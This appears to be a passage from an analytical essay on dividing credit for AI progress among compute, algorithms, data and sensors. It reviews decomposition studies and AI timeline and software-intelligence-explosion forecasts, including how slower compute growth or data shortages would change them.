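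Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, and hardware was responsible for roughly half of that gain. The factoring record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose 10,000-fold over two decades, but Grace could not tell how much of the improvement came from hardware.

Grace often estimated the software contribution by subtracting a rough figure for hardware from total progress, so anything else that helped, including more training data, would count as software. She also warns that some of the fields attracted attention because they had improved quickly. AI Impacts, which summarises the report, notes that machine learning seemed to progress faster after 2013, so Grace's ratio is a poor guide to current models.

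A better method is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, Koch and colleagues did this for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and for a harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers. Between about 2001 and 2020, computers became around 20 times faster. The software became about 9 times faster for the ordinary problems and 50 times faster for the harder ones. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for 42% of the total speedup on the ordinary problems and 57% on the harder ones. Although the two kinds of problem are closely related, software contributed more than hardware only on the harder ones.

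Ho and colleagues also describe a similar contest that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran in 2020 for programs that solve logic problems. Modern programs on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as old programs on computers from 2019, so better programs and better computers helped about equally. This contest is unusually close to a test of the frozen-compute reading.

These programs don't learn from examples, though, so they have no equivalent of a training run or a dataset. Their developers also used modern computers, which they wouldn't have had in a real freeze.

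### Fields that rely on instruments

Some other uses of computers depend heavily on measuring instruments, so they could in principle show how much sensors contribute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape) and oil exploration.

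"Explains" is a statistical term here. The percentages are R² values, which measure how closely performance follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. A high R² shows that performance and computing power changed together, but it doesn't mean that progress would have been 94% smaller without faster computers.

Thompson and colleagues also tested whether changes in computing power from one observation to the next coincided with changes in performance. This guards against mistaking two unrelated upward trends for cause and effect.

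| Field | R², levels | R², changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 73% to 94% | 0.4% to 37% |
| Protein folding | 87% (5 programs) | 95% (4 changes) |
| Oil exploration, BP only | 85%, after removing a time trend | 18% |

The second figure is much lower except in protein folding, where there are hardly any observations. That doesn't refute a causal effect, because designers may need years to make good use of a faster computer. Thompson and colleagues also point to experiments, such as those in which the US weather agency NOAA runs a forecast for longer than usual to check that more computing would improve it. These are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 94% of past improvements.

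None of these calculations has a separate term for instruments. Thompson and colleagues separate out only computing power and leave everything else, including labour and all other equipment, in the remainder. Instruments could have contributed more than that remainder, which is 6% for the three-day forecast, because they improved over the same period as computers. If a weather service doubled its computing power and its number of satellites on the same schedule, a calculation that included only computing power would attribute the gains from both to computing power.

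Weather forecasts draw on more than 10,000 surface stations, about 1,000 upper-air stations such as weather balloons, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft, hundreds of radars and over 200 satellites. NOAA's average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Thompson and colleagues associate each tenfold increase in computing power with a third of a degree less error, but this figure may include some benefit from better observations.

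In oil exploration, companies send vibrations into the ground and record the reflections. Drilling succeeds about 70% of the time with three-dimensional surveys and 30% to 35% without them. A three-dimensional survey needs both detailed recordings and enough computing power to interpret them, so neither could have produced this gain alone. BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, after adjusting for the easier sites having already gone. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of computing power from the effect of the recordings.

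Predicting how proteins fold also depends on instruments. Researchers score the predictions against structures measured with X-rays or nuclear magnetic resonance, and some programs start from the measured structures of similar proteins. Thompson and colleagues mostly analysed the harder problems, where no similar structure was available. Even for these, with only five programs, they could not have separated the effect of more measured structures from that of more computing.

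Comparing the other fields with chess and Go, which need no instruments, does not show how much instruments matter. The R² is 88% for chess, close to the values for the other fields, and 49% for Go, well below them. The difference between the two games is larger than any that could sensibly be attributed to instruments. Chess also shows that a high R² can be misleading, because better software clearly mattered a great deal even though computing power explains 88% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, needed far more computing power.

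### What a sensor term would require

To add sensors to a Shapley calculation, researchers would need to know how well a system performs with each of the eight combinations of old or new sensors, old or new algorithms, and less or more compute. They would then average each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the three factors can be added. They could estimate some combinations with an equation, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, but only if the records included enough cases where the sensors changed and the other factors didn't.

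Weather forecasting may be one of the easier fields in which to divide the credit. A weather service can run the same model on the same computer with and without the readings from its newer satellites. It could then repeat the test with older models and smaller computers. Researchers testing a driving or robot model this way would also have to retrain it for each combination of sensors, algorithm and compute.

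As with the retraining test proposed earlier, researchers would need to estimate what people would have recorded at the old sensor prices. Suppose the number of images available for training grew 100-fold and the extra images received 25% of the credit for progress. If the number would still have grown 40-fold at the old camera prices, cheaper cameras account for the remaining factor of 2.5. That is 20% of the growth in orders of magnitude, so cameras would get roughly 5% of the credit. If the number would have grown only 10-fold, cameras would get about 12%.

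These numbers are invented, and none of the decompositions above contains the estimate they depend on. The images column in the vision study has no information about camera prices, and most of the text in the language study never passed through a sensor. The remainders in the other studies combine too many causes to isolate the effect of any one. For weather and oil, the calculation may also have credited part of the instruments' contribution to compute, leaving that part out of the remainder.

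## How forecasts use rates of algorithmic progress

Many forecasts of AI start by estimating how much effective compute a milestone would require. The date then depends on how quickly effective compute grows:

years remaining = (required effective compute − current effective compute) ÷ growth per year

All three quantities are in orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress is part of the growth figure, so the forecast date depends on whether that progress is 3× or 10× a year, which is disputed.

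Suppose a milestone needs a million times more effective compute than the best systems have now, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone is 6 / 1.18, or 5.1, years away. If algorithms improve 10× a year instead, it is 3.5 years away.

The next table repeats the calculation with the growth of compute cut in half, to 0.35 orders of magnitude or about 2.2× a year.

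| Years to close the gap | Algorithms start at 3× a year | Algorithms start at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5× a year | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Compute growth halves and algorithmic progress halves too | 10.2 | 7.1 |

In the 3× column, closing the gap takes almost three years longer if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. That is more than the 1.6-year difference between the two columns in the top row. For forecasts that expect compute growth to slow, what drives algorithmic progress may therefore matter more than its current rate.

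By the same formula, sensors would have to add 0.29 orders of magnitude a year to bring the 5.1-year date forward by one year. That alone would nearly double effective compute every year. In the earlier invented budget, a year's fall in lidar prices bought 2.7% more data. Even if that were worth as much as 2.7% more compute, the date would come less than three weeks sooner.

### Progress that depends on time

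Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was an influential early forecast of this kind. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then projected growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast that reviews earlier ones.

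Epoch AI published a similar model in 2023, using what it calls the Direct Approach. It bases the required compute on how much text a human judge would need to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. A scaling law converts that amount of text into training compute. Epoch AI describes its inputs to this step as highly speculative, and some came from a poll of its staff.

For algorithms, the model uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers. At that rate, the wait in the example above would be about 5.5 years. Epoch AI then multiplies the rate by a guess at how progress toward transformative AI compares with progress in computer vision. The median multiplier is about 0.66, which means slower progress toward transformative AI than in vision.

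The appendix gives a different starting rate, with a mean of 0.55. The spread of this rate matches that of an earlier staff poll that the vision estimate was supposed to replace, so the rate may be out of date. Applying the multiplier to it gives a median of about 0.37, which happens to be close to the published 0.4.

In both models, algorithmic progress depends on time. If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, the algorithms in Epoch AI's model would keep improving on schedule until they approached a limit, with a median of about five orders of magnitude. This corresponds to the middle row of the table. The model gave a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

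### Progress that depends on research

Other forecasting models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, calculate algorithmic progress from the resources that go into research, including compute for experiments and AI systems that do some of the work. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the AI Futures Project says the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses newer data on both. Updating the rates can therefore move a forecast by about a decade without any change to the model's structure.

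As of December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model estimates the required effective compute from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the model, research effort depends on coding work, experimental compute, and skill at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste").

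The group's previous model treated labour as the only input to algorithmic progress. Adding experimental compute made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later, and assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about another year. In most of the new model's simulations, software still contributes more than half of the progress toward general AI. That agrees with the share reading if software includes data, but it follows from the model's assumptions about the future rather than from measurements of past progress.

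The model has no separate term for data and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thinks modeling data properly would probably lengthen the forecast a little. He moved his personal median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks.

A much simpler version appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa. It has 8 parameters instead of 33. The central equation is

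growth in S per unit of time = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ say how much labour and compute help, and β says how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing by 1 − f concentrates the human researchers on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people are available for each of the rest.

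Kwa's ranges for the exponents include an α of 0.2 and a ζ of 0.7. With those values, automating 90% of research tasks multiplies research output by 10^0.2, or 1.6. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, which multiplies output by 2.6^0.7, or nearly 2, every year, so one year of compute growth contributes more than that automation. The model has no data term. Kwa sets the rate of algorithmic progress at 5× a year for January 2026 and names it as one of the model's two main uncertainties.

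### What happens when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make algorithmic progress depend on compute even more directly. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to research:

growth in A per unit of time ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute and λ is the exponent on it. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which depends on E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so

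yearly growth of A = (λ/β) × yearly growth of E

with growth in orders of magnitude. Algorithms that improve 3× a year while compute grows 5× a year imply a λ/β of about 0.68. If compute growth then halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too, as in the bottom row of the first table.

Whitfill and colleagues find that time horizons should then grow at half their previous rate as well. When they add human researchers to the equation, the growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%, assuming the number of researchers keeps growing as before. They also estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, slightly above the 3× that Epoch AI's review gives for the same study.

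They applied the model to OpenAI's reported spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They project that AI systems will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

The model relies on a stable relationship between compute and time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. Allowing for this increases the delay for week-long tasks from 2 years to 7.

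The same equation can also illustrate the frozen-compute reading. If E stops growing, algorithmic efficiency after t years has risen by a factor of

(1 + βrt)^(1/β)

where r is the initial growth rate in natural logarithms, about 1.1 for 3× a year. Kwa's range for β runs from 0.3 to 1. Over five years with frozen compute, algorithms would improve between 6.5× and 26×, compared with 243× if they had kept improving 3× a year. Even from a starting rate of 10× a year, the gain would be at most about 145×. Five years of compute growth at 5× a year, with algorithms frozen instead, would be worth 3,125×.

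On these assumptions, the frozen-compute reading is false by a wide margin. But the assumptions leave out any help AI systems give with the research, an effect emphasised in the other recent models.

| Forecast | What drives algorithmic progress | Does slower compute growth slow it? | How data enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Time | No | No separate term |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Time, up to a limit | No | In the scaling law that sets the compute requirement |
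| AI Futures Project | Research effort, including experimental compute | Yes | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms |
| METR | Human labour, automation and compute | Yes | No term |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Experimental compute | Yes, in proportion | No term |

None of the five has a term for sensors.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI could make research more productive, which would lead to better algorithms and then to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or compute. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be greater than 1:

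- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort
- how much research effort rises with AI capability
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency

They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grew about 3× a year. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for the third. A 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so a 15% rise adds about one point.

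One extra point of capability must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%. That would raise algorithmic efficiency by 15%, which would add another point, and so on. If one point raises research effort by less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers later reported working 4× faster with a newer model. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each extra point is growing.

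Like the other forecasts, this result depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3×, and research effort still grows 3×, the first number rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be high enough. A gain of 2×, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would bring only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress.

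Research effort may also have grown faster than 3× a year recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore seems reasonable but uncertain.

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. For example, AI might become very good at making code run faster on existing chips but not help to design better networks. If the code already runs at half of the chips' maximum speed, AI could at most double its speed. In one test, AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

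### OpenAI's prediction errors

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of figures that bears on whether progress is accelerating. It shows how well the company's models predict its internal code after pre-training, measured by log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token (lower is better). If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and an error of 0.76 means 47%.

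GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with an error of about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, notes that the error barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He groups research and compute together, so his explanation doesn't help with the share reading, which needs them separated.

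The series can't separate them either, because it gives only each model's final error. A model could predict code better because OpenAI trained it with more compute, used a better design or included more code like OpenAI's own. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need at least the training compute and some comparison runs with the method or data held fixed.

Even the total gain in effective compute is unclear. Some of the error is unavoidable, and Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know how much. For a scaling law with exponent a and unavoidable error L∞, the gain between two models is

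((old error − L∞) / (new error − L∞))^(1/a)

Suppose a is 0.1, close to the values that Gundlach and colleagues found for small transformers. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 6× as much compute if L∞ were zero, 95× if it were 0.5 and 750× if it were 0.6.

Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measures error. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 90 tokens instead of 100, and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the error per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Such a change could hide progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

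As Pachocki acknowledges, the measure also misses the gains from reasoning. Reasoning models were introduced during the flat years after GPT-4, and benchmark scores rose quickly. Pre-training may therefore have accelerated in 2026 without a similar acceleration in overall capability. The test also consists of code, so a model could learn a great deal from video of physical work without improving its score.

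Pachocki's account is compatible with the result from Cunningham and colleagues. Their threshold applies to progress with staff and compute held fixed, while OpenAI was increasing its investment, so a steep fall in error doesn't show that AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration. But Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, which would be much stronger evidence.

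### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

Even if AI could do most of the research, it might run short of data to learn from. Forethought argued in September 2026 that a data shortage would slow a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI software while compute grows slowly, but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

Forethought points out that better software needs less data as well as less compute, so a forecast based on better software doesn't have to assume that the supply of data will grow. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

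Data quality is harder to improve. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself. AI will also have less data about new methods. AI systems learned about transformers from millions of articles and programs written by people, and nothing comparable will exist for a design that an AI has just invented.

Forethought expects these obstacles to lengthen each step by a similar proportion. In an invented example, three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without data problems. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

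That conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If data made the first step 1.5 times slower, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but they can't be tested yet because nobody has observed AI research beyond the human level.

Forethought is more worried that limited compute would slow progress. Its earlier report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describes the returns to software research with a number, r. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. The newer essay says that if holding training compute fixed would halve the rate of algorithmic progress, because some gains depend on scale, the estimate of r would halve too. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and progress would slow down.

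Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an earlier news article that also includes an interview with Forethought's Tom Davidson, presents the opposing case. In it, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI needs data to master AI research in the first place. Much of what good researchers know isn't written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even a more efficient learning algorithm would lack the data to learn it.

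Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that experts have to design the tasks and that the number available to hire is limited. In his own work, which trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, there is a shortage of people who are good at attacking AI systems.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Forethought accepts Reed's main concern, that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. They differ more on what happens after that automation. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, while Reed expects small delays to add up to several years. McIntyre's evidence is the most direct, but it concerns current methods, and Forethought's argument depends on AI finding better ones.

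### Recording physical work

Forethought expects AI to learn the rest of the economy's jobs after it has mastered AI research. It suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, that would give AI about 300 years of experience.

For a physical job, this would produce about 640,000 hours of video if each person worked 160 hours a month. That is somewhat more than Generalist AI's half a million hours, and all of it would cover a single occupation. At the invented prices used earlier for head cameras, the cameras would cost $400,000 and the extra pay $3.2 million.

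Cheap cameras would mainly reduce the cost of collecting the recordings quickly. A developer could finish in two months instead of four by recruiting 2,000 people instead of 1,000. Total pay would stay the same, but the extra cameras would cost $400,000. If each person needed a $75,000 instrument, which is what lidar once cost, the extra instruments would cost $75 million. Sensor prices could therefore affect a forecast for jobs that ordinary cameras don't capture well, such as those that depend on force or touch.

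Four months of recordings would be enough only if AI could use data about as efficiently as people do, and current systems are far from that. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. Forethought argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks should also work on physical ones, much as the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and robot control. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects AI to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

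Reed's own example also involves cameras. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore one and explained their work aloud, he thinks it would take months to record enough data, the first attempt at training would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data. Companies might also refuse to share recordings of what makes them competitive, and Forethought considers this a larger uncertainty than whether the recordings could be collected. Cheaper cameras wouldn't remove any of these delays.

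If Patel is right, a forecast for physical work needs a second calculation, with recordings in place of effective compute. Suppose a robot needs 45,000 times as many recordings to raise its success rate from 75% to 99%, as the most favourable robot study implied. Generalist AI's collection grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, or about 4.4× a year if that pace continued. At that rate, a 45,000-fold increase would take a little over seven years, compared with 5.1 years in the compute example.

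Adding 2.7% a year from cheaper sensors would bring the date forward by about a month and a half, compared with about a year and a half for a method that needed a tenth as much data. Sensor prices would matter more if sensors made up most of the cost of a recording, or if cheaper sensors let developers record skills that existing collections lack.
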